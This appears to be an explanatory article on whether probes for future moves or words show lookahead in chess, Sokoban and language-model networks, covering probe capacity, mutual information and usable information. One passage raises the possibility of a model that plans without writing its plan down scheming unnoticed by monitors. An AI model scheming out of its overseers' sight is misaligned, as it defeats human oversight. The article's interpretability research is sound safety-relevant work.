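# Nonlinear Probes as Evidence of Lookahead in Neural Networks

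## What is a probe for future moves, and what would its success be evidence of?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers inside a larger neural network. Those numbers are hard for people to interpret, and a probe is an easy way to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. Researchers trained many early probes to predict facts about the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Some later probes predict the network's future outputs, such as the move a chess network will favour two turns from now or a word that a language model will write several words later. Researchers often take the success of such a probe as a sign that the network planned. That inference is disputable, especially when the probe is powerful enough to work out the future move or word itself.

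### Layers, activations and frozen networks

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Roughly, each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to those sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with the input.

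*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess network with 15 layers. Each layer has 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, or about 49,000 for a single position. A language model has a similar list of activations for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The numbers in the last layer have an agreed meaning because they become the probabilities of the possible moves or next tokens, but nobody assigned a meaning to the activations in the layers between the input and the last layer.

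Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed attaching a small classifier, called a probe, to each layer of an image-recognition network and measuring how well it could identify the object in the picture. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A probe, like a thermometer, must not disturb what it measures, so the researcher first freezes the network's weights, and training then changes only the probe.

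The probe is trained with ordinary machine learning. The researcher runs the frozen network on many inputs, records the activations at a chosen layer, and labels each record with the true value of the property. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's weights to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Belinkov (2021) points out in the review *Probing Classifiers* that the resulting score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the network, although people usually report it as a fact about the network.

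The score that matters is the probe's score on held-out data, which was not used to train it. A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples, and Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would be meaningless. Held-out testing detects memorisation, but not whether a probe has learned a general method for working out the answer, since such a method works equally well on new examples.

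### Linear and nonlinear probes

The simplest probe is linear:

softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b holds one constant per answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching weight in that answer's row, adds up the products and adds the constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A linear probe can have very few weights. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) probed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its smallest probe read the 32 activations for one square of the board and chose among five answers, which takes 160 weights.

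A probe with one hidden layer inserts an extra step:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The first table, W₁, computes new weighted sums. The function g is usually the ReLU, which replaces every negative sum with zero. The second table then scores the answers using the output of g. Without g, the two tables would be equivalent to a single table, and the probe would be linear again. A network of this form, with one or more hidden layers, is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

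In a linear probe, each activation counts for or against an answer by a fixed amount, regardless of the other activations. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, which lets the effect of one activation depend on another. For example, a linear probe can't detect whether two activations, u and v, each either 0 or 1, differ. With only two possible answers, it checks whether pu + qv + c is above zero. This sum must be above zero for the pairs (1,0) and (0,1), and adding those two conditions gives p + q + 2c > 0. It must be below zero for (0,0) and (1,1), and adding those gives p + q + 2c < 0. No weights satisfy both. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, because max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u) equals 1 exactly when u and v differ, but the probe is then computing something that no weighted sum of the activations contained.

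Researchers usually try an MLP probe because networks may well store information in ways that a linear probe misses. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid of walls and open squares, and tried to recover a map of the grid from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. This gap is weak evidence for their view that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. Each probe received the activations together with the coordinates of the cell in question, and a linear probe can only add the separate contributions of these two inputs. It is therefore poorly suited to marking a goal whose location varies from grid to grid, even if the activations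 clearly encode that location.

Researchers have also used nonlinear probes other than MLPs. Jenner and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which multiplies activations from one square by activations from another. Arghal and colleagues used small transformers, the architecture of language models, to decode an agent's planned route. These families of probes differ widely in how expressive they are, meaning how many complicated functions they can represent.

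### Future moves, future squares, future words

A future-state target is a property of a state or action that comes after the input. In the chess case, the probe has to predict the move two turns ahead, after the network's side moves and the opponent replies. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues labeled each square by whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. The five labels are up, down, left, right and never. Once a box has left a square, that square's label refers to the next push from it, if there is one.

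For text, the probe's target is a later word. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-J-6B prompts such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". They tried to predict both "New" and "York" from the activations at the word "in".

None of these labels can be read off the input; someone has to continue from it to find them. Bush and colleagues could label a Sokoban position only after the agent had finished the level. They collected 3,000 episodes for training their probes and another 1,000, on separate levels, for testing. Arghal and colleagues labelled each starting position with the first ten actions the model then took. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) had language models complete 1,200 passages, always taking the most likely next token, and used the completions as labels. For chess, Jenner and colleagues took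 their labels from a puzzle collection that lists the best line of play for both sides.

The label for a future move can come from the network's own play or from an engine or solution book. The network's own play gives the move it will make, even if that is a blunder, while an engine or book gives the best move. The two agree only where the network plays well. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only the puzzles that their network solves, arguing that there is no reason to expect a network to represent a winning line it fails to find.

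### Predictable, computed, used

Suppose the probe does well on held-out positions. People draw three different conclusions from that, often without separating them.

The most modest claim is that the future state is *predictable* from the activations, which is close to what the experiment measures. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a companion post to Hewitt and Liang's work on probes, gives a testable version of this claim, which is that the activations have features that a specified family of functions, after a specified kind of training, can use to predict the property on held-out examples better than some baseline. The claim should include all of these qualifications, and it is not a claim that the network plans.

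A stronger conclusion is that the network itself *computed* the future state and the probe only reads the result from the activations. Being able to predict the future state from the activations does not establish this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. The model needs only the current number to produce the next one, and a probe that can find the current number can do the remaining additions itself.

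The strongest of the three claims is that the network *used* the future state to choose what to do now. A network might compute something without using it, or carry information irrelevant to its task. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training sets in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help a network with its task. Even so, probes could learn to predict it from the activations.

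Game-playing networks show the same gap between prediction and use. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one linear probe to predict where boxes would move and another to predict where the agent would move. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, were 86.4 and 72.3. The researchers then edited the network's activations to change each probe's output, and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. Although both probes predicted well, the behaviour matched an average of 49.3% of the time for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. A failed edit does not prove that the network ignores the information, since the edit may have left contradictory activations elsewhere.

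Lookahead here needs both of the stronger claims to be true: the network works out future moves or states, and these inform its present choice. Some definitions of planning are stricter. Bush and colleagues require an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, and Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for generating several plans and picking the best. A network could follow a single line of play a few moves deep and act on what it found without comparing that line with others.

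### Why it matters whether a network looks ahead

Part of the interest is scientific, since a chess network that plays well might be reasoning about future positions or might be applying a very large number of rules of thumb to the current one. The rest comes from worries about what kind of thing an AI system is.

One old way of putting this is the contrast between agents and tools. A passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives Google Maps as an example of a tool, because it generates and displays a route but leaves the user to decide whether to follow it. "Agent" has no settled definition, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) acknowledges. The index instead lists four properties that agentic systems have to some significant degree, one of which is long-term planning. Evidence of internal planning therefore counts towards calling a system an agent, but it isn't enough on its own, since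 a route finder also works out future turns before it recommends the first one.

A system's behaviour may not reveal whether it plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, which its inputs and outputs do not determine. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimising for anything. Finding out whether a network is an optimiser therefore requires examining its internals, and probes are among the first tools available for doing so.

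Whether a network plans or follows rules of thumb affects how it may fail in situations unlike its training. A network that follows rules of thumb may become incompetent, while one that chooses actions by predicting which will bring about a favoured outcome may stay competent but pursue the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it no longer needed. If a planner has the wrong goal, predicting consequences better could make matters worse, because the planner would pursue that goal more competently. Hanna and Ameisen add that a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs monitoring its text.

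Jenner describes the chess paper's results as interesting science but "only mildly useful for AI safety" in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

### Did the network do the work, or did the probe?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asks whether a high score for a grammar probe means that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the linguistic task. The paper's concern is that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task that could be learned from the input itself. The companion post compares this to training a classifier to recognise objects in photographs, which does not show that the camera had learned to recognise them. The problem is at least as serious for future moves. A chess position contains what a strong player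 needs to find the next few moves, so activations that record the position contain it too, whether or not the network looks ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes the corresponding point about text, that a high-capacity probe can fit a mapping from activations to future states that the language model does not implement. The score alone would not distinguish this probe from one that reads out a finished plan.

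## How can a probe predict the future if the network never worked it out?

Hewitt and Liang's worry about grammar probes extends to future moves through a short argument. Take a task without randomness, such as a puzzle with fixed rules and a set sequence of moves. The present state x then fixes the future state y, so some function F gives y = F(x). The network turns x into a list of activations, h = N(x). Suppose that no two states produce the same activations. Then h identifies x, which means that a function N⁻¹ leads back from the activations to the state, and

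y = F(N⁻¹(h))

The future state is therefore a function of the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recall a standard result that an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function of inputs in a fixed range, although it may need very many hidden units. So some MLP predicts y from h, and with enough data a researcher may be able to train it. This argument doesn't depend on what the network does with x, so it applies equally to a network that only copies its input.

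The argument shows that a probe could succeed this way, but not that any particular probe did. How much it weakens the evidence from a real experiment depends on how well its premises hold in that experiment.

### Do different inputs give different activations?

Many steps inside a network discard information. A ReLU erases the differences between negative numbers, and normalisation gives the same result for two lists of numbers that differ only in scale. Two inputs might therefore end up with identical activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that this does not happen, reasoning that there are vastly more possible lists of real numbers than sentences. That is plausible, but training rather than chance determines which lists a network produces.

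*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are analytic, which roughly means smooth enough for a power series to describe them around every point, this distance is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.

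One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass that token's code through unchanged separate them. If they differ earlier, an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, can be set to copy the first differing token to the end. Randomly drawn initial weights have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. Gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of weights, but it doesn't flatten a region with volume into one without, so the probability stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

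The researchers also looked for coincidences in six real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting two lists as the same was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found none.

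The proof requires smooth components, so it does not cover every network. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately but leaves ReLU networks outside the formal treatment. A ReLU network can have a region of weight settings in which every hidden unit is off for both inputs, and the argument about volume then fails. The theorem also doesn't apply to the networks that play chess and Sokoban, because they are not language models. For these networks, a researcher can check the premise more directly by training a probe to recover the current board.

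### Precision, data and position

Two lists of activations can differ by too little for a computer to tell them apart, because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that the last-token activations of some pairs of prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts grow. The prompts in each pair are identical except that one repeats the final token once more. In Gemma 7B, the activations for strings of repeated digits were nearly indistinguishable at machine precision by a length of about 50, so a probe on the last token could hardly have recovered the number of digits. More varied digits delayed the effect. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers.

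For ordinary text, numerical precision seems to matter less. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 256 levels and found that no two sampled prompts had the same rounded activations. With 16 levels, 1,713 pairs did.

Limited data and computing power are more serious obstacles. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small. But their algorithm reads the activations at every position and runs the model to test one candidate token after another. A typical probe reads one position and learns only from examples. The researchers left efficient recovery from the final position alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one input fits the activations.

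Attempts to recover text from a single position have had partial success. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate last-token activations into a form that a second language model could turn back into text. With 640,000 training passages, they recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages from Wikipedia. More training data improved recovery throughout the range they tried, though with diminishing returns, and longer passages were harder to recover.

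Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, recovered about 35% of the tokens from 16-token texts with a small Llama model, but only about 5% from 512-token texts. A weak decoder does not fully explain the low figure. On 512-token texts, Badger's method recovered 33.5% of the tokens from a small transformer trained to reproduce its input, 5.0% from one trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% from an untrained one.

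A probe can do poorly even on an easy target if it has too little training data. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep MLP probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, and compared them with probes that received only a fixed code for each word. If BERT's activations identify the word, a perfect probe on them can't do worse than one given only the code. Yet in six of the eleven languages the BERT probes failed to beat the others, which the researchers attributed to finite training sets.

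These limits give less support than they seem to for inferring lookahead from a probe's score. A probe needs only the parts of the input that the future depends on, and the next few moves in a chess position may depend on a handful of pieces. A probe on a game network can also read the activations for the whole board at once. So although we can't assume that a large probe can always compute the future, its practical limits don't prove that it didn't.

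### When the future depends on the network's own choices

The state of a Sokoban level ten moves from now depends on which moves the network makes. If the network always takes its top choice and nothing else is random, the present still determines the future, but F now includes the network. Calculating F means running the network on x, applying the move it selects, and repeating this from each new position. The completions in *Where's the Plan?* are an example, since the prompt determined every later token. If the network samples its moves at random, or an unpredictable opponent replies, the present determines only the probabilities of different futures, and no probe can predict more accurately than those probabilities allow.

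To simulate such a future, a probe has to imitate the network as well as the rules of the game. This is easy where only one move makes sense and may be very hard elsewhere. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes with 10,240 parameters to predict their Sokoban agent's actions one to ten steps ahead from all of a layer's activations. The probes beat the baseline only slightly. The researchers think this is because the activations represent paths the agent plans to follow but usually leave it unclear which one it will follow.

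Adding hidden layers to a probe does not guarantee that it will succeed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probed language models as they played repeated games, looking for conclusions that took one or more steps of inference. A probe with two hidden layers lost accuracy as the number of steps rose, just as a linear probe did.

### Eight junctions

A toy case shows how computation can be divided between the network and the probe. A token moves along a track with eight junctions, each with a switch that is on or off at random with equal probability. The token's heading reverses only at junctions where the switch is on. The network sees all eight switches and must output only the heading after the first junction.

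Write s₁ to s₈ for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The required output depends on s₁ alone. The token leaves the last junction with its heading reversed if an odd number of switches are on, so the final heading is the parity of the eight bits. The task gives the network no reason to work this out. Consider three networks that all do the task perfectly:

- Network A copies the eight switches into eight activations.
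- Network B does the same and also stores the final parity in a ninth activation.
- Network C keeps s₁ for its output, and stores the parity of the first four switches, p, and the parity of the last four, q.

None of them looks ahead, since the final heading does not influence the output. They differ in how much of the final heading they have computed.

On network A, a probe with 8 hidden ReLU units can do the whole calculation. Let n be the number of switches that are on. Each hidden unit adds up all eight activations and subtracts a constant, from 0 for the first unit to 7 for the last. The probe then combines them as

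f(n) = max(0, n) − 2max(0, n − 1) + 2max(0, n − 2) − … − 2max(0, n − 7)

As n increases from 0 to 8, f alternates between 0 when n is even and 1 when n is odd, so it equals the parity of n. With n = 3, for instance, the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Multiplying f − ½ by a large enough number and applying the logistic function gives probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The probe has 81 parameters, with 64 weights and 8 constants in the hidden layer and 8 weights and 1 constant at the output.

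On network C, the token ends up reversed exactly when p and q differ. The two hidden units from the earlier example, max(0, p − q) and max(0, q − p), are enough to detect this. A probe that reads p and q therefore needs 9 parameters, with 4 weights and 2 constants in the hidden layer and 2 weights and 1 constant at the output. On network B, a linear probe needs only 2 parameters, a weight on the ninth activation and a constant.

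A linear probe's performance on A and C is clearest when measured in bits. The two final headings are equally likely, so someone with no other information has 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true heading, and its gain is 1 bit minus that loss. The probes just described gain almost the full bit.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe with two answers, gains exactly 0 bits on A. With all its weights at zero, it always predicts 50%, and its loss is 1 bit. A small change to one weight could lower the loss only if that switch were correlated with the parity, and none is, because the parity is still 50/50 given any seven of the switches. The loss is therefore flat in every direction there, and because it is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, a flat point is its minimum. The same reasoning gives 0 bits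 on C, since neither p nor q alone carries any information about whether they differ.

A linear probe would look better if it were scored by accuracy instead of bits. On C, the rule "reversed if p or q is 1" is right in three cases out of four. On A, the rule "reversed if at least five switches are on" is right for 163 of the 256 possible settings, or 64%. A linear probe can express both, since they are threshold rules. Logistic regression gains no bits from them because its confidence must grow with distance from the threshold. On A, it would be most confident of a reversal when all eight switches are on, but the token isn't reversed in that case.

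The MLP probes on A and C and the linear probe on B all predict the final heading almost perfectly, so a researcher who saw only their scores could not tell that A has computed nothing about it.

### Ways to succeed without lookahead

The probe on network A succeeds by *simulating forward*. It uses a record of the switches to compute where the token will end up, as a person watching the track could. Something similar may have happened with Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that MLP probes recovered the board from its activations with far fewer errors than linear probes. The current board is not a future state, but someone given only the moves has to calculate it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe did this calculation.

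One result suggests that MLP probes cannot calculate the board from just any record of the moves. On a network with random weights, their error rates were about 26%, hardly better than those of linear probes. This is not conclusive, since random weights may scramble the moves into a form that is harder to use.

A probe can also succeed by memorising which answer goes with which input. Testing on held-out data catches this only if the test cases are really new. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict it. An MLP probe reached 92.8% accuracy on held-out sentences and a linear probe reached 71.2%, because most of the words in those sentences had already appeared in training. The eight junctions have only 256 settings, and 2,000 random training examples will probably include all of them, so a probe could pass any held-out test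 by storing a table of answers.

Some probes rely on features of the input that correlate with the future. The parity example is clean but unusual because its switches are fair and independent, which rules this out. If each switch were instead on only one time in ten, two or more would rarely be on together, so the rule "reversed if any switch is on" would be right 85% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing "not reversed". A linear probe on network A can apply this rule without simulating anything.

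It is easy to build such shortcuts into an experiment by accident. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gave a language model written descriptions of branching paths with rewards at the ends, and planned to probe for the end of the path that the model did not choose. In all 300 pilot cases checked, this was the end with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by comparing numbers. Sion replaced the target with a state midway along the path, but noted that a decoder with access to the links could still find it by working backwards from the lowest reward. A probe can also infer the target from the chosen move, or rely on how common a word is. *Where's the Plan?* tested for reliance on common words by comparing its probes with a baseline that used only token frequency.

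Finally, a probe may *finish a calculation that the network began*, as on network C. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts later work on Othello-GPT, which found that linear probes could recover the board after all when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Whether a disc that is "mine" is black depends on whose turn it is, so converting between the two sets of labels means combining two yes-or-no facts in the same way as p and q. The original MLP probes may have done that conversion themselves.

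Linear probes can also finish a calculation when the missing step is a sum. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict their Sokoban network's value, its estimate of the reward still to come. They think the probes probably count the squares the agent will step on, since that number almost fully determines the value and other probes can read the agent's future path from the activations.

Finishing a calculation is the only one of these routes that requires the network to have done part of the work, and that part can be large or small. A network that stored the parity of each pair of switches would leave more of the calculation to the probe than C does, and less than A does. A probe with 4 hidden units and 25 parameters could finish it, and would gain the same single bit.

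## Is there a real difference between reading an answer out and computing it?

The probe computes the token's final heading on network A but only looks it up on network B. Pimentel and colleagues argued that this seemingly obvious difference disappears under what they consider the natural definition of probing, and later researchers had to change the definition to restore it.

### Probing as estimating mutual information

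Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating the mutual information between a network's activations, R, and the property of interest, T. Someone who knows only how often each value of T occurs has an uncertainty of H(T) bits, called the entropy of T. Someone who also sees R, and can do unlimited calculation, has a smaller uncertainty, H(T|R). The mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

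H(T|R) is the average of −log₂ p(t|r), where p(t|r) is the true probability of the value t given the activations r. Nobody knows these true probabilities, so the researcher trains a probe to supply estimates of them, q(t|r). The probe's average loss, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ q(t|r). Subtracting one average from the other gives

H_q(T|R) − H(T|R) = average of log₂ [p(t|r) / q(t|r)]

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, so the probe's loss can't be lower than H(T|R). It follows that

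I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. For parts of speech in English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a deep MLP probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the mutual information is at least 3.38 bits. Because a weaker probe would give a looser bound, Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

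This is also why they call Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, a "false dichotomy". If probing measures mutual information, these are not alternatives, because a probe that learns the task gets closer to the true probabilities p(t|r), which it can do only if R carries the information.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original question by rearranging the same equations:

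H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

A probe's loss can be low because the activations carry a lot of information or because the KL divergence is small. On their account, a small divergence means that the probe has learned the task. This separates computing an answer from reading it out in principle, but not for the eight junctions. There H(T) and I(T;R) are both 1 bit for all three networks, so the loss equals the KL divergence. It is close to zero for both the MLP probe on A, which computes the heading, and the linear probe on B, which looks it up.

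### Why mutual information cannot show lookahead

According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing cannot increase mutual information. For any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

The reason is that anyone who has R can calculate f(R), and so can't be worse off than someone who has only f(R). Now let X be the network's input and N(X) its activations. If different inputs always give different activations, the function N⁻¹ recovers the input, and applying the inequality twice gives

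I(T; X) ≥ I(T; N(X)) ≥ I(T; N⁻¹(N(X))) = I(T; X)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT's activations for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. This conclusion depends on their assumption that no two sentences have the same activations. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover BERT, because BERT is not a decoder-only transformer.

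If no two chess positions share activations, a position and the activations computed from it carry equal information about the move two turns ahead. This is true whether the network searches, applies rules of thumb or has random weights, so even a perfect measurement of mutual information could not tell these networks apart. Sion makes a similar point about language models, whose activations contain nothing that was absent from the prompt. On this view, we need to explain how the network represents, organises and uses what it was given.

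Comparing the activations with a control does not avoid the problem. Pimentel and colleagues define a control function c, which removes some information from the activations, for example by keeping a word's identity and discarding its context. The *information gain* is then I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)). They estimated it for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words. In English, BERT gained 0.55 bits, or 12% of the labels' 4.48 bits of entropy, over fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. But with perfect probes, as they acknowledge, the gain would measure how much context matters to English grammar rather than a property of BERT. Likewise, if a control kept only the last move of a chess game, the gain would measure how much the rest of the position matters to what happens next.

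Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract. They urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously and named one paper that might already have done so.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

That paper was by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with a chosen family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes or all MLPs of a certain size. Let H_V(T|R) be the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach or approach when they see R, and let H_V(T|∅) be the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information, or V-information, is

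I_V(R→T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. A smaller family may extract less.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with, for example, the topic of the message. But an ordinary reader or language-processing program would learn almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text. If V consists of such programs, decryption raises the usable information from nearly zero to a substantial amount.

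The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because it assumes that whoever receives R can apply f, however much computation that takes. Predictors in V may be unable to apply f. If so, a network that applies f creates information that they can use.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept that a sentence and its activations have the same mutual information with any property, but conclude that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. In one of their examples, a code gives every sentence its own whole number, which has as much mutual information with the sentence's grammar as BERT's activations do but is far less useful.

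The eight-junction example shows what the new definition achieves. The numbers in the table are bits of information about the final heading.

| Measure | Network A: switches only | Network B: switches and final parity | Network C: two half-parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Usable by linear probes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Usable by MLPs with 2 hidden units | less than 1 | 1 | 1 |
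| Usable by MLPs with 8 hidden units | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Linear usable information separates B, which has stored the answer, from A, which has only copied its input, but it doesn't separate C from A, although C has done most of the calculation. The third row does separate them, because two hidden units are enough to finish C's calculation but too few to compute the parity of eight switches. In the last row, the probes can compute the parity themselves, so C and A are again not separated.

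A high value in the linear row would not prove that a network had learned to compute the future. Suppose the eight switches fed a very wide layer of ReLU units with random weights. If the layer were wide enough, some weighted sum of its outputs would equal the parity, and a linear probe with enough data would gain the full bit. The layer would have created usable information, but only because weighted sums of many random nonlinear features can match almost any function of the switches.

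Systems with equally simple rules can differ enormously in how much computation it takes to predict their future states. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models to predict cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, and a fixed rule set each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. The models saw the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under every rule, the first row determines the later one, so the two rows have ample mutual information. The models soon predicted rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, almost perfectly. They made no progress on rule 30, and on rule 54 they kept improving slowly as computing power increased.

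These were large models trained for the purpose, not probes, but the result affects how to interpret a probe's success. A probe could calculate the future from a record of the present if doing so is as easy as under rule 15. If it is as hard as under rule 30, a modest probe that predicts the future must be using more in the activations than a record of the present.

### Usable information beyond a baseline

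Usable information can be present in the input before the network does anything. Suppose a sign beside the track displayed the final heading, and the network copied both the sign and the switches into its activations. A linear probe on those activations would gain 1 bit, even though the network had not computed the heading.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, subtracting the score of a probe on a baseline such as the raw input, can hide information that the activations add. The activations may also lack information that the baseline has, and subtraction counts that loss against the gain. Imagine a game in which the future move is one of two equally likely options. In three-quarters of positions the move is plain from the board, so a linear probe on the board gains 0.75 bits. One of the network's layers holds the answer for the remaining quarter only, and a linear probe on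 that layer gains 0.25 bits. Subtraction gives the layer a score of −0.5 bits, even though it holds the answers that are hard to get from the board.

Hewitt and colleagues' alternative is to give the probe both. If B is the baseline, the *conditional* usable information is

I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

Estimating the layer's contribution takes two probes. The first receives the baseline joined to the activations, and the second receives the baseline joined to a list of zeros. In the imagined game, the first probe gains 1 bit and the second gains 0.75, so the layer contributes 0.25 bits. For the sign, the layer contributes zero.

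They tried the method on ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its fixed word vectors, using linear probes for parts of speech. Subtracting the word vectors' score from each layer's score gave a gain of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline from the first layer to the second was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already supplied.

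*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) treats the baseline more generally, as a set of information chosen to suit the scientific question. For lookahead, the natural choice is the current board. If the activations add usable information about future moves beyond what the board provides, the network has computed something that the probes in V could not compute themselves. But that computation may not be about the future. For example, a chess network might mark which pieces are under attack. This is a fact about the present, but it takes some work to compute and would help a linear probe predict the next capture.

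### Limiting the examples instead of the probe

V-information assumes that the researcher finds the best predictor in V, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, moved away from Pimentel's earlier position by making the amount of data part of the definition. They model the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs about how activations relate to the property and updates them on N labelled examples, d_N. The *Bayesian mutual information* is the reduction in the agent's average loss when it sees the activations:

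I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

The symbol θ stands for the agent's adjustable parameters. As N grows, the value approaches the ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and the V-information if they don't. How quickly it rises matters because, if the activations encode a property in a convenient form, the agent should need only a few examples to learn to extract it. Description length also depends on the amount of data, but it increases without limit as the dataset grows.

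Unlike mutual information, the Bayesian version can be negative. Suppose T and the activations R are independent fair coin flips, and an agent with no data believes that they match two times out of three. Without R, its loss is 1 bit. With R, it puts a probability of 2/3 on a match, which happens only half the time, so its average loss rises to about 1.085 bits and the Bayesian information is about -0.085 bits.

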